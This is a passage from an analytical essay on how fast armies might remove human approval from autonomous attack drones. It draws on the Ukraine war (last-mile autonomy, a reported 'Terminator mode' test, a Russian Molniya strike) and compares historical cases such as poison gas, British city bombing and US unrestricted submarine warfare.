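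The lessons from Patriot about human behaviour are probably the ones that apply best to other weapons. Boredom, misplaced trust and training by rote are not unique to missile defence, and a drone operator who has seen the software choose correctly a hundred times is likely to stop checking it closely. The confusion over the launchers could also happen in any force that improvises a new approval step during a campaign.

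An army is less likely to restore human control over attack drones as quickly as the Air Force restored it over Patriot. In 2003, Patriot batteries killed allied aircrew, whose own services investigated the deaths, and the Air Force had the authority to stop the batteries from firing. If drones attack farm machinery behind enemy lines, the army that sent them may never find out, and the people they harm have no authority over that army.

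## What drones in the Ukraine war show about the speed of the change

Patriot crews stopped approving each shot because missiles came too fast, but in the Ukraine war the main pressure to give up human control comes from jamming. Both armies use huge numbers of cheap drones, update the software during the fighting, and have less reason than a peacetime defence ministry to wait for reviews. If pressure alone makes an army give up human control quickly, these armies should have done so.

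### Why jamming leads to last-mile autonomy

A pilot usually steers an attack drone by watching video from its camera. The video link tends to fail near the end of the flight, when the drone drops behind trees and buildings and gets close to the jammers that protect the target. If the picture disappears a few seconds before impact, the drone will probably miss a moving vehicle. In 2024 an unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters that the hit rate of manually controlled drones had fallen to 30–50 per cent, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. The official thought drones with computer vision might reach 80 per cent.

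Computer vision makes last-mile autonomy possible, in which software steers the drone through the final seconds of an attack. A human is still in the loop, because the pilot chooses the target, such as a vehicle, and marks it in the picture while the link to the drone still works. The software then follows that patch of the image and steers towards it, even if the link is lost.

Russian forces first used machine vision on attack drones in mid to late 2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025). Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that both sides now use last-mile autonomy routinely. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells an add-on module starting at $150 and claims that it raises hit rates two to five times. Last-mile autonomy may therefore recover many of the hits an army loses to jamming while keeping human approval,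 which would weaken the motive to remove that approval.

Software that locks on to a target the pilot has marked is more useful against jamming when it can lock on from farther away. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that the range of recognition software had grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat. At 100 kilometres per hour, a drone can now lose its link about 36 seconds before impact, instead of 11, and still hit the target. If jamming cuts the link farther out than that, the pilot can't mark a target. The army then has to protect the link, for instance with a fibre-optic cable or relay drones, or let software find the target.

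### What software needs before it can pick the target

| Task | Last-mile autonomy | Software that picks the target |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the area | The pilot flies the drone there | The drone compares its camera view with stored images of the ground |
| Finding a target | The pilot searches the video | The software detects and classifies objects |
| Leaving out friendly troops and civilians | The pilot judges | Developers and planners set limits before launch |
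| Following the target | The software tracks what the pilot marked | The software tracks what it chose |
| Finding nothing to attack | The pilot decides what to do | The drone follows a rule written in advance |

American Tomahawk cruise missiles already navigated by stored images in the 1980s. Finding and judging targets is harder. A tracker can follow a marked patch of the picture without recognising what it shows, but software that picks the target has to recognise it. As late as June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War wrote that drones with machine vision could not distinguish targets on their own. According to CSIS, recognition software also needs a constant supply of new battlefield data to stay accurate as the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys.

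Hindustan Times points out that a drone that chooses its own target can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one with last-mile autonomy. An army that buys computers for last-mile autonomy may therefore also be making drones whose human control can be switched off in software, whether or not it intends to switch it off.

### Ukraine's figures and what "a human decides" covers

In September 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced that successful strikes using AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year, and that its forces were using more than 70 AI and computer vision systems for strikes (*Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*). The ministry gave no starting number, so the total could still be small. The army may also have just bought more of the software, so the increase doesn't show that the software improved.

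The ministry had just tested guidance modules from seven companies. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, detect and lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it after the pilot let go of the controls. Six companies passed by hitting the target at least twice in three attempts, and the ministry recommended their modules for purchase.

This is a low standard for a weapon that would have to work without a person. If a module hits with probability p, its chance of passing is 3p² − 2p³, so one that hits half the time passes half the time. The published scenario also had just one target vehicle and no mention of decoys or civilian traffic, so it tested whether a module could hit a vehicle but gave little evidence of whether the module would choose the right one.

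The same announcement states that "a human still makes the decision to carry out a strike", which could mean that a person approves each target or only decides to send the drone. РБК-Украина's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026) reports that soldiers will decide whether to use automatic guidance on a particular mission, which is different from approving a target. According to Euromaidan Press (2026), the ministry described long-range drones that operators fly to a designated grid area, where onboard systems take over navigation and targeting. If "targeting" includes choosing what to hit, a person has approved only the area.

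Some units say they keep stricter human control. Major Danylo Polozhukhno of a Ukrainian drone regiment says in 24 Канал's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* that his soldiers' drones can lock on to a target, track it and steer themselves over the last metres, but that his unit uses none that select and attack targets without an operator.

Other weapons are harder to classify. Ukraine fired more than 10,000 Hornets, American-made loitering weapons with a range of over 200 kilometres, at targets in Russia in about three months. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said that most of these strikes used AI guidance and targeting. The Hornet can reportedly detect, track and engage targets by itself, but how often it chose the target is unclear. A smaller drone from the same company,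 the Bumblebee, can work with or without a pilot, including under jamming, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026). If it can also choose a target without the pilot, it is a weapon already in service whose human control can be switched off.

### The "Terminator mode" test

The clearest account of an army switching such a mode on, published by New Scientist on 10 June 2026, comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, chief executive of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. He said at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy in London that ten quadcopters had flown towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar about two years earlier. SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026) reports that the drones flew 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes and then entered what he called "Terminator mode", in which onboard software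 looked for targets and attacked them.

Nobody could step in after that, because the drones had no link and sent no video. Kokhanovskyy said that "everything it sees will be killed". Human pilots later inspected the area with other drones and found what he described as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

The story rests on Kokhanovskyy's word, as nobody has released video of the attacks and Ukraine's defence ministry did not comment. The inspection took place afterwards in a heavily contested area, where artillery or piloted drones could also have killed the soldiers. Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in autonomous drones and told reporters that he would love to operate without Ukraine's restriction on them. However, if he had invented the story, he would probably have claimed more than two or three hits from ten drones, and he volunteered that the army "never implemented it" more widely.

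Even the date of the test is uncertain. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) puts it around mid-2024, but SOFX places it during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, and the main counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023.

If the account is true, it supports part of the overnight view, because human control ended during a ten-minute flight through a mode that developers had already installed. But about two years later, Ukraine had still not adopted that mode widely, despite the heavy jamming.

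### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The other case involves Russian drones and has better evidence. On 6 July 2026, about six small fixed-wing Molniya drones flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front. One struck the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. It killed Oleksiy Svirin, 41, Roman Karpiy, 48, and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student.

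The New York Times published its investigation on 24 August. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the evidence, which came from Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage of this drone and other Molniyas that struck the city:

- The drones carried video cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
- None of the six or so drones in the group was transmitting radio signals.
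- Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers inside the drones. These are consumer products that cost a few hundred dollars.
- The computer's contents were not encrypted. The specialists could see stored images of the terrain, and they said the code showed what kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise and attack.

The missing antennas and the radio silence are good evidence that nobody was flying the drones, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates could also lack antennas and stay off the radio. Only the code shows that the software could choose a target. The reporters saw and photographed the computers in two wrecks, but Ukrainian officials described the code to them. The newspaper did not show the wreck of the drone that killed the three people. Russia has not publicly confirmed autonomous targeting (Outlook India, 2026). Ukraine has an interest in how the world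 sees Russian weapons, though that does not make its findings wrong.

According to the investigators, the operators chose the petrol station and the software chose what to hit there, most likely the propane tanks. How autonomous the drone was depends on what it would have done if it had seen no tanks there. If it could attack only that station, the operators chose the target and the software chose only the aim point. If it would have gone on to attack matching tanks elsewhere, the software was selecting targets itself. Hindustan Times takes the second view and writes that the operators sent the drone to an area without designating a target. The limits written into the drone's code could settle this, but nobody appears to have published them.

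The drone hit a wall as it approached, so the deaths do not show that its software mistook people for a target. A pilot might have steered around the building or might have hit it too. But Russian operators had chosen to attack a petrol station in a city, and no approval step would have protected civilians from that decision.

### Switching control off and never fitting it

According to Kokhanovskyy, somebody switched on a mode near Chasiv Yar. The Molniya over Zaporizhzhia was built without the radio link that an operator would have needed to control it. Other Molniyas have that link, so Russia had made a new version of an existing drone with different equipment as well as different software, which is closer to fitting new parts in a workshop than to changing a setting on a screen.

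Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice* explains that the version without a link gives off no radio signals, so most Ukrainian detectors cannot pick it up and jammers have no link to cut. A lock that needs a live command could not work on this version, because the drone has no link to receive the command.

The Russian change still seems to have been quick once the drones were ready. Ukraine dates the first tests in Zaporizhzhia to May 2026, about two months before the fatal strike. According to UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*, Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's president on defence technology, has since said that Ukrainian forces detect dozens of autonomous Molniyas a day in that sector. If he is right, Russia went from tests to daily use within months.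 The lead time was longer because it includes development before May, and nobody outside Russia seems to know when that began.

### Why Ukraine did not repeat the test widely

Kokhanovskyy says the project stopped because of existing restrictions, according to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*. The scope of those restrictions is unclear. dev.ua describes a ban on using AI in the final stage of attacks on enemy personnel, while SOFX describes a rule that a person must verify every strike. It is also unclear whether the restrictions already existed at the time of the test. If they did, somebody either made an exception or ignored them.

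Poor results are another possible reason. One academic told New Scientist the test must have shown that keeping humans in the loop works better, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). The test used too few drones to confirm that. If three of the ten hit something, the success rate was 30 per cent, at the bottom of the range for piloted drones under jamming, but the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

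The comparison with last-mile autonomy may matter more. If last-mile autonomy really hits its target 80 per cent of the time, dropping human approval will bring more hits only if software that picks its own targets does better than that. Ukraine may have left that mode unused because it had a better option in most places.

A drone that attacks anything in a given area could also kill Ukrainian soldiers. УНІАН's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових*, which relays an Ars Technica report, notes that such attacks need careful planning and risk hitting friendly troops or civilians.

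Later Ukrainian tests help to separate these explanations. Mykhailo Fedorov, who was defence minister until 17 July 2026, told the New York Times that Ukraine had spent recent months testing a fully autonomous AI system in occupied Crimea. By his account in Цензор.НЕТ's *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль*, the drones attacked fuel stores and military equipment and killed no civilians. Crimea is far from Ukraine's own front-line troops, which suggests that the risk of hitting them was part of the problem. The choice of targets would also fit a ban that covers only attacks on people, but fully autonomous strikes would break a rule that a person must verify every strike, unless tests are exempt.

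The technology also took time. In July 2025 Fedorov told RBC-Ukraine that fully autonomous drones might still be years away, and about a year later he was describing the tests in Crimea. He has since said that long-range drones that need no link are extremely difficult to develop and that not every manufacturer succeeded, according to Charter 97's *Экс-министр обороны Украины Федоров рассказал о проекте M&M's* (2026). The article also relays a claim by The Atlantic about a planned attack on Moscow's airports with thousands of AI drones. The magazine's sources said that President Volodymyr Zelensky held the attack back because it might hit civilian aircraft. Fedorov disputes parts of the story and would not discuss the operation. If the account is true, a leader under great pressure still refused one use of these weapons because it might kill civilians.

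It would be clearer how much each explanation matters if records of the first test gave the date and wording of the restriction, what each of the ten drones attacked, and how piloted drones performed nearby in the same week. The government's next decision may also help, since officials at the London event indicated that it was discussing looser rules with defence companies. If the government loosens the rules and units near the front start using such modes within weeks, policy was probably the main obstacle. If the units still hold back, the software or the danger to their own troops probably matters more.

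The public learned of the Terminator test about two years after it happened, too late to be warned of that first use. The New York Times reported the Zaporizhzhia strike after seven weeks because Ukraine had the wreckage of a Russian weapon and good reason to show it to reporters. An army has no such reason to publicise its own tests, and Small Wars Journal notes that drones without a link may leave few operator logs or video feeds. The small number of known cases is weak evidence that armies have held back, since either side may have run other, undisclosed tests.

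## How long earlier restraints took to abandon

Neither Ukraine nor Russia has published the date on which it decided to try attacks without an operator, so the lead time in their war is only partly known. For older restraints, historians can usually date the decision, the first use and the point at which the forbidden method began to work. Those dates make it possible to test the claim that a software change would be faster than past collapses of restraint.

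Five cases cover a fair range of abandoned restraints: Japan's exit from naval limits in the 1930s, recent withdrawals from the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, German poison gas in 1915, British bombing of cities from 1940, and the American order for unrestricted submarine warfare in December 1941. The important facts in each case are what the state had to build or learn first, how long it took to reach first use and then effective use, and what outsiders could see.

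### Battleships, mines and gas

Japan's exit from the Washington Naval Treaty was the slowest. The 1922 treaty limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, and required two years' notice to leave. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936. In November 1937 the Japanese navy began building the battleship Yamato, of roughly 64,000 tons and with 18-inch guns. It entered service in December 1941, seven years after the notice.

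The notice was public, but the ships were harder to track. CNAS points out that the treaty had no verification provisions, perhaps because its drafters assumed that states could see their rivals building battleships. Japan hid the size of the battleship Yamato, and in 1938 it declined to tell Britain, France and the United States whether it was exceeding the old limits.

Outsiders also missed a weapon that the treaty did not limit. *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017) recounts that Japan expected the naval treaties to leave its fleet outnumbered, and worked from the early 1920s until 1935 on an oxygen-fuelled torpedo with far more range than any other. In 1940 a Japanese informant described it to the American naval attaché in Tokyo. The US Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, which developed the Navy's own torpedoes, dismissed the report because it did not believe Japan could have built a better torpedo.

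The mine withdrawals were quicker and far more open. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines lets a state leave six months after it notifies the United Nations. The defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended leaving in March 2025, and Finland said on 1 April that it also intended to leave. The three Baltic states gave notice on 27 June and their withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025. Finland gave notice on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, and their withdrawals took effect on 10 January and 20 February 2026 respectively.

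On those dates the five states regained the right to have mines, though they did not necessarily have any. Finland had destroyed about a million by the end of 2015. Finland and Lithuania planned to start production in 2026, and Poland also decided to make its own. None of the five had reported laying mines when its withdrawal took effect. They were at peace and may never lay them unless Russia attacks, so the case shows how long it took to make mines legal again, but not yet how long it would take to use them.

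A state that is in an armed conflict when its six-month notice period ends remains bound by the treaty until the conflict is over. Ukraine, which was already at war, announced in mid-2025 that it was suspending the treaty's operation rather than withdrawing, although the treaty has no provision for suspension.

Germany needed only about four months to prepare its first large gas attack. In late 1914, with the western front at a standstill, the chemist Fritz Haber proposed releasing chlorine from cylinders and letting the wind carry it into the enemy's trenches. German industry already made chlorine in large quantities, but the army had to collect nearly 6,000 cylinders, form and train a special unit, dig the cylinders in at night and wait for the right wind. It released the gas near Ypres on 22 April 1915.

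Defenders fled the attack at once, leaving a gap several kilometres wide. But the German command had treated the attack largely as a trial and had too few reserves nearby to exploit the gap. The date of first use is also debatable, because Germany had fired shells filled with an irritant at Russian troops at the end of January, with little effect in the cold.

The Hague Declaration of 1899 had banned projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. It did not mention cylinders, and CNAS notes that Germany exploited this loophole. About a week before the attack at Ypres, a German deserter described the cylinders to his captors and showed them a protective mask, but most commanders discounted his warning. Even with Germany's example to copy, Britain took five months to reply with gas, at Loos on 25 September 1915.

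### British bombers

Britain entered the Second World War with a declared policy of bombing only military objectives. On 15 May 1940, the day after German aircraft bombed Rotterdam, the cabinet authorised attacks on industry in the Ruhr, and the bombers took off that night. In December it approved a raid meant to do as much damage as possible to a German town centre, and the air force attacked Mannheim within days. A directive of 14 February 1942 made the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers, the bombing campaign's main target.

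Each order took effect quickly, but the bombers were bad at carrying it out. In August 1941 a British study of photographs taken during raids found that only about a third of the crews who claimed to have attacked their target had come within five miles of it. Between 1940 and 1943 the air force built up the heavier aircraft, radio navigation aids and specialist target-marking crews it needed. In late July 1943 it burned down much of Hamburg and killed tens of thousands of people. If effectiveness means being able to destroy a city, the air force took about three years from the first decision to achieve it. Historians disagree about whether the bombing did much to win the war.

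The Germans could see the raids and estimate the size of the force, but they could not read the British directives. For the first two years, the bombing was so inaccurate that they could not reliably tell from its results what the British were aiming at.

### The submarine order

The American submarine order is the closest of the five to a change of mode. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 and a protocol of 1936 barred submarines from sinking a merchant ship until they had taken its crew to a place of safety, and a lifeboat on the open sea did not count as one. To obey this rule, a submarine had to give up its concealment, which was most of its protection. A captain could break the rule without any new equipment by firing at a freighter as he would at a warship.

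The United States was an unlikely country to adopt unrestricted submarine warfare. Holland notes in *The US Decision to Conduct Unrestricted Submarine Warfare* that it had entered the First World War chiefly because German submarines sank merchant ships without restriction. The US Navy's submarine doctrine of April 1939 still gave priority to attacks on enemy warships and limited attacks on trade to convoys and armed merchant ships. But it allowed "unrestricted commerce destruction" if commanders ordered it as a "last resort". The doctrine therefore already provided for lifting its own restriction, much as Patriot's software already included an automatic mode.

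Joel Holwitt, an American submarine officer and historian, traces the decision from its beginnings in a chapter of *Commerce Raiding* (Elleman and Paine, 2013). In November 1940 Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the Navy, concluded that if the United States had to fight Germany and Japan together, it should hold Japan back mainly by cutting off its imports. Surface ships could not blockade Japan until the Navy controlled the western Pacific. Submarines could start cutting off imports sooner, but only if they attacked without warning.

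Stark and his planners then drafted war plans that barred merchant ships from "strategical areas", supposedly to protect the fleet. During 1941 the term came to mean zones for unrestricted attack, which the planners expected to declare as soon as war broke out. In late November Stark told Admiral Thomas Hart, commander of the Asiatic Fleet, that if war came, Hart would receive authority for unrestricted submarine and air warfare.

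The first bombs fell on Hawaii shortly before eight in the morning on 7 December. According to Holland, Hart ordered unrestricted warfare about two hours later without consulting anyone. Stark issued his order at 5:52 p.m. in Washington, about four and a half hours after the attack began: "Execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare." He had met President Roosevelt briefly beforehand, but Holland finds no evidence that they discussed the policy. The order abandoned the principle that civilian ships have the right to sail without interference, which HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan* describes as a bedrock of American foreign policy.

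The lead time depends on which of these steps counts as the decision. The Atsutasan Maru, usually credited as the first Japanese merchant ship sunk by an American submarine, went down nine days after Stark's order, under three weeks after his message to Hart, and about thirteen months after his first memorandum. The Navy could act within hours because senior officers had spent a year working out what they would do. An army could prepare in the same way to drop human approval, and its final order would then look far more sudden than the decision behind it.

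The captains and crews had no such preparation. Before the war Dick Voge, who commanded the submarine *Sealion*, thought any captain who broke the treaty rules might be hunted down as a pirate. He later wrote that the order had been as startling as the Japanese attack. Officers at Pearl Harbor seem to have had few moral objections after the attack. But Holwitt (2009, *Execute Against Japan*) stresses that the submarine force had never trained for this kind of war. Some captains were too cautious and lost their commands, and crews had to work out new tactics in combat.

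### Twenty-two months to a reliable torpedo

The torpedoes were a bigger problem than the training. The Mark 14, the main American submarine torpedo, carried a secret exploder that sensed a ship's magnetic field and was supposed to set off the warhead beneath the keel, where ships have no armour. *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the Bureau of Ordnance's official history, describes a test on 8 May 1926 in which a torpedo with the new exploder sank an old submarine. The Bureau did not conduct another destructive test before the war because it wanted to save money and keep the exploder secret. The fleet did not learn of the device until 1941.

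The torpedo had three serious faults, and each made the next harder to find. It ran about ten feet too deep. Nobody noticed in peacetime because the instrument that recorded depth had the same error as the mechanism that controlled it, and because crews set practice torpedoes to pass under the target to avoid damage. Once crews corrected for the error with shallower settings, more torpedoes exploded too early, because they met the ship's magnetic field some distance from its hull. Switching off the magnetic feature stopped that, but left crews relying on the contact exploder, which often failed on a square hit, so the best-aimed shots were the most likely to be duds.

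On 24 December 1941, the submarine Sargo fired 12 torpedoes at four targets and missed them all. In the summer of 1942, Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood had submarines fire torpedoes into fishing nets to measure how deep they ran. By then, according to Cox, Pacific Fleet submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes with little success. The Bureau admitted the depth error on 1 August. The Pacific Fleet switched off the magnetic feature in 1943, on 24 June by Cox's account and 24 July by the Bureau's history. On 24 July 1943, the submarine Tinosa fired 15 torpedoes at a large tanker and claimed 12 hits, but only the first two groups of shots produced explosions. Its captain kept one torpedo and took it back for examination.

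Crews could not rely on their torpedoes until October 1943, about 22 months after the order. *Damn the torpedoes* (2017), a thesis on the faulty torpedoes, gives the same month and argues that the submarines could at least have slowed Japan's landings in the Philippines if their torpedoes had worked.

The repairs took so long partly because the Bureau blamed the crews, and the figures seemed to support the Bureau. A report from the Pacific submarine command in mid-1943 listed only nine contact failures in more than 1,800 torpedoes. Some captains reported hits with over 60 per cent of their shots and others with under 10 per cent, using the same equipment, which looked like a difference in skill. An early explosion could also look like a hit through a periscope. An army that tries to measure its software's errors from combat records could make the same mistake, particularly if its operators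 see only the last frames of video.

Some captains switched off the magnetic exploder before they had permission. Cox reports that they then exaggerated the size of their targets to justify firing so many torpedoes at each. As a result, their headquarters was misinformed about how its own weapons were being set. If operators at the front can change a drone's mode, their commanders may know no more about its current mode than an outsider does.

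### What the submarines achieved, and when

American submarines sank 180 ships by the end of 1942, 335 in 1943 and 603 in 1944, or roughly 14, 28 and 50 a month. German submarines had sunk as many Allied ships in two months of 1942 as the Americans sank Japanese ships in that whole first year. Even so, Japan lost more shipping in 1942 than it built. The campaign might be called effective within a year if the aim was only to shrink Japan's merchant fleet, but it did not stop Japan's oil imports until early 1945.

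The change of rule caused only part of the delay. Torpedoes that ran under freighters would also have run under battleships, so the submarines would have done badly at the task they had trained for too. The change of rule added to the delay because tactics were unsuitable and captains had prepared for a different kind of war. Nobody can neatly separate this from the delay caused by the torpedoes. However, the aggressive patrols that set an example for other crews began in January 1943, months before the torpedoes were reliable, which suggests that learning mattered apart from the torpedo repairs.

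The poor start also helped the Americans in one way. The first attacks warned Japan that the restraint was gone, but their poor results led Japanese commanders to think the submarines were not much of a threat. The commanders reportedly noticed in August 1943 that the torpedoes had improved, but did not begin systematic convoys until March 1944, when the campaign was close to its peak.

The Navy never rewrote its rules to match what it was doing. In April 1944 it reissued its instructions on naval warfare, which still required submarines to obey the London treaty. Holwitt argues that this left captains to find their own limits. One captain, Slade Cutter, sank three fishing boats in three days in late 1943. Disgusted, he asked Lockwood what to do about such boats, and Lockwood told him, "let your conscience be your guide."

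Another captain, Dudley Morton, had gone much further that January. After sinking a transport, the Buyo Maru, he had his crew fire on survivors and their lifeboats, reasoning that any soldier who reached shore might kill Americans. Many of the men in the water were Indian prisoners of war. The sinking and its aftermath killed 195 Indians and 87 Japanese. The unrestricted order had dropped the old rule without replacing it, so captains had to set their own limits. Holwitt considers the shooting a direct consequence of the order, though he concedes that Morton might have done it anyway.

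### Restraints on having and restraints on using

| Case | What had to come first | Decision to first use | Decision to effective use | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's exit from naval limits | Battleships of a new size | Seven years from notice to the first ship in service | Arguably never | The notice, but not the ships' true size |
| Mine ban withdrawals | Six months' notice and new stocks | No reported use when the withdrawals took effect | Not yet known | Nearly everything, from the first announcement |
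| German gas | Cylinders, trained troops and a suitable wind | About four months | The same day, though without reserves to exploit it | A deserter's warning, which most commanders discounted |
| British city bombing | Nothing for the first raids; better aircraft and navigation for results | Hours in May 1940, days in December | About three years | The raids, but not the directives |
| US submarine warfare | Nothing for the first shot; working torpedoes and new tactics for results | Nine days from the order to the first sinking | About 22 months to reliable torpedoes | The sinkings, but not the year of planning |

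How soon a state first used a weapon depended mainly on whether it already had one. Japan had to build its battleships, Finland has to replace its mines, and Germany had to turn an industrial chemical into a weapon soldiers could release from a trench. Britain and the United States already had the bombers and submarines and their crews, and had only promised not to use them in certain ways. They broke those promises within hours or days of an order.

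An army's weapons stocks are a better guide than a treaty's wording to how quickly it could abandon a restraint. The 1899 declaration restricted the use of gas shells but not their possession. Germany had no effective gas weapon in 1914, however, so breaking the restraint took as much preparation as if the declaration had banned possession.

CNAS studied a much larger set of arms control agreements and found that complete bans on a weapon have mostly held, while agreements that allowed submarines and aircraft but limited how states could use them failed in war. It attributes the difference mainly to how clear the rules were and whether forces could practically follow them. Submarines, for example, had trouble complying with a rule that made them surface beside every freighter. The time needed to build a banned weapon may also help bans hold, because it gives rivals a chance to notice and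 respond, but the evidence does not show how much it helps.

Human control in a switchable weapon is a restraint on use. The army already owns the drones and flies them every day, and has at most undertaken to have a person approve each attack. If the bombers and submarines are a guide, the first attack without approval could come within hours of an order, because the army would not have to build anything or wait out a notice period. A drone that needs an extra computer before it can attack alone is more like the gas cylinders at Ypres, because the equipment has to be installed first.

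Some of the proposed designs would leave out the onboard computer or put an air gap between it and the firing circuit. Militaries would then lack the means to fire these weapons without human control, rather than having the means and choosing not to use it.

Software has almost no speed advantage over earlier changes in reaching first use. Stark's order also needed no new equipment, and it spread as fast as radio could carry it. Software's advantage is more likely to come afterwards. A developer can correct a fault in code and send the new version to thousands of drones in a day, while the Navy had to redesign a firing pin and modify its torpedoes. Drones in daily use with last-mile autonomy have also had far more realistic trials than the magnetic exploder had.

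But most Navy captains came home and could describe what had gone wrong, and Tinosa even brought back a torpedo. An army gets nothing back from a one-way drone without a link, so it may take longer to notice faults, even though they are easier to fix. The gap between first and effective use might shrink from years to months or weeks, but it would probably not disappear unless the army had already tested the independent mode well.

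### The restraints that held

All five restraints in the table broke down, because lead times can be compared only where a state abandoned a restraint. The table therefore cannot show how often states do so. Poison gas in the Second World War shows that a restraint on use can last through a long war even when states could break it very quickly. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas but not its possession, and several major powers declared that it would no longer bind them if an enemy broke it. They held stocks during the war and could have used them at short notice. Yet they did not use gas on the battlefield against enemies able to reply in kind, even when they faced defeat. CNAS attributes this largely to fear of reprisal.

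The two slowest changes, to battleships and mines, also happened in peacetime, when the governments had less reason to hurry, while the three faster ones happened in war. Five cases are too few to separate the effect of having to build a weapon from the effect of being at war. The case of gas suggests that both matter, since Germany had to build a weapon and still took only four months.

The dates also depend on judgment. Counting the submarine decision from November 1940 lengthens the interval from nine days to thirteen months, and a lower standard for effective bombing would shorten the three years considerably. Most choices of date would still leave a gap between first and effective use in those two cases, but its exact length means little.

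None of the five changes involved software. Patriot's switch to automatic fire in 1991 and Ukraine's decision not to repeat its Terminator test more widely are closer matches, but they are only two cases, and one rests on a manufacturer's account. A better comparison would include every weapon whose independent mode stayed off during a war, but an army has little reason to disclose a mode it is not using.

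## How much warning there would be

Armies rarely disclose independent modes that they are not using, so outsiders may first learn of one from the people it has attacked, or years later, as with Ukraine's Terminator test. A short lead time makes such surprises more likely, but the amount of warning also depends on how quickly outsiders realise what is happening:

warning time = lead time − recognition delay

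The recognition delay is the time from the decision to abandon a restraint until outsiders recognise the first sign of it. They have to believe the sign as well as see it, and most commanders at Ypres did not believe the deserter's warning.

The following three cases are invented.

| Invented case | Lead time | Recognition delay | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state has to build a stockpile of a banned weapon | 6 months | 2 months | 4 months |
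| An army's drones have an untested independent mode, which needs trials and trained crews | 8 weeks | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| An army has already tested the mode and trained its crews | 3 days | 10 days | −7 days |

A negative warning time means that outsiders recognise the change only after the first use. In the last case, the enemy needs a week to examine wreckage and work out that no operator chose the targets. Even if better intelligence let the enemy recognise the decision as soon as the general staff made it, the enemy would have only three days' warning, which may not be enough to hand out decoys or move its launchers.

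Outsiders get more warning than the lead time only if they recognise a sign before the decision. The army with the tested mode gave such signs when it ran its trials and trained its crews, which it had to do just as the army with the untested mode did, but years earlier. Seeing those trials would not necessarily have given an observer years of warning, because many armies run similar trials and never give up human approval.

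### Why many signs are weak evidence

A sign is useful as a warning only if it is likelier when a state is about to abandon a restraint than when it isn't. Let p be the probability of abandonment before anyone sees the sign. Let a be the chance of seeing the sign if the state is about to abandon the restraint, and b the chance of seeing it otherwise. Bayes' rule then gives the new probability:

p × a ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

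The figures below are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often these signs appear. All three rows start from a probability of 5 per cent.

| Sign | Chance of seeing it before abandonment | Chance of seeing it otherwise | New probability of abandonment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A routine software update | 95% | 90% | About 5% |
| Exercises without operator links | 60% | 20% | About 14% |
| Making a banned stockpile | 80% | 1% | About 81% |

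The exercises are three times as likely when abandonment follows as when it does not, but seeing them raises the probability of abandonment only from 5 to about 14 per cent, because most situations do not end in abandonment. In 10,000 situations like this, 500 would end in abandonment and 9,500 would not. Outsiders would see the exercises in 300 of the 500 and in 1,900 of the 9,500, so abandonment would follow 300 of the 2,200 sightings.

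The stockpile is strong evidence because a state that means to keep its promise has almost no reason to build one. If 10 per cent of such states built stockpiles as a precaution, finding one would raise the probability that a state means to break its promise only to about 30 per cent. A software update is very weak evidence because armies update their software all the time, probably most often when they expect to fight.

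Even inspectors with very good access could raise false alarms. CNAS suggests that devices inside weapons might monitor the software continuously and alert inspectors to any change. But it warns that if a state improved its software just before a conflict, the alert could lead other states to assume it was breaking the agreement.

Several weak signs can add up. Suppose outsiders saw two independent signs, each three times as likely to appear if an army is about to abandon human control as if it is not. The probability of abandonment would rise from 5 per cent to about 32 per cent. But the signs are rarely independent, because an army that holds exercises without operator links will probably also buy drones that can fly without them, whatever it intends. An analyst who treated the two signs as independent would overestimate the probability. That could be dangerous if the analyst's own army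 fears being second, since 32 per cent is above the one-in-five threshold at which the army in the earlier example would drop human approval itself.

### What outsiders could still see

Military exercises are the most natural place to look for warning signs. Altmann wants a treaty that requires states to accept observers at exercises and inspections of bases. European states already accept something similar under the Vienna Document, an agreement on military transparency. Altmann would prefer the observers to come from a treaty body, like the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, rather than have states inspect each other.

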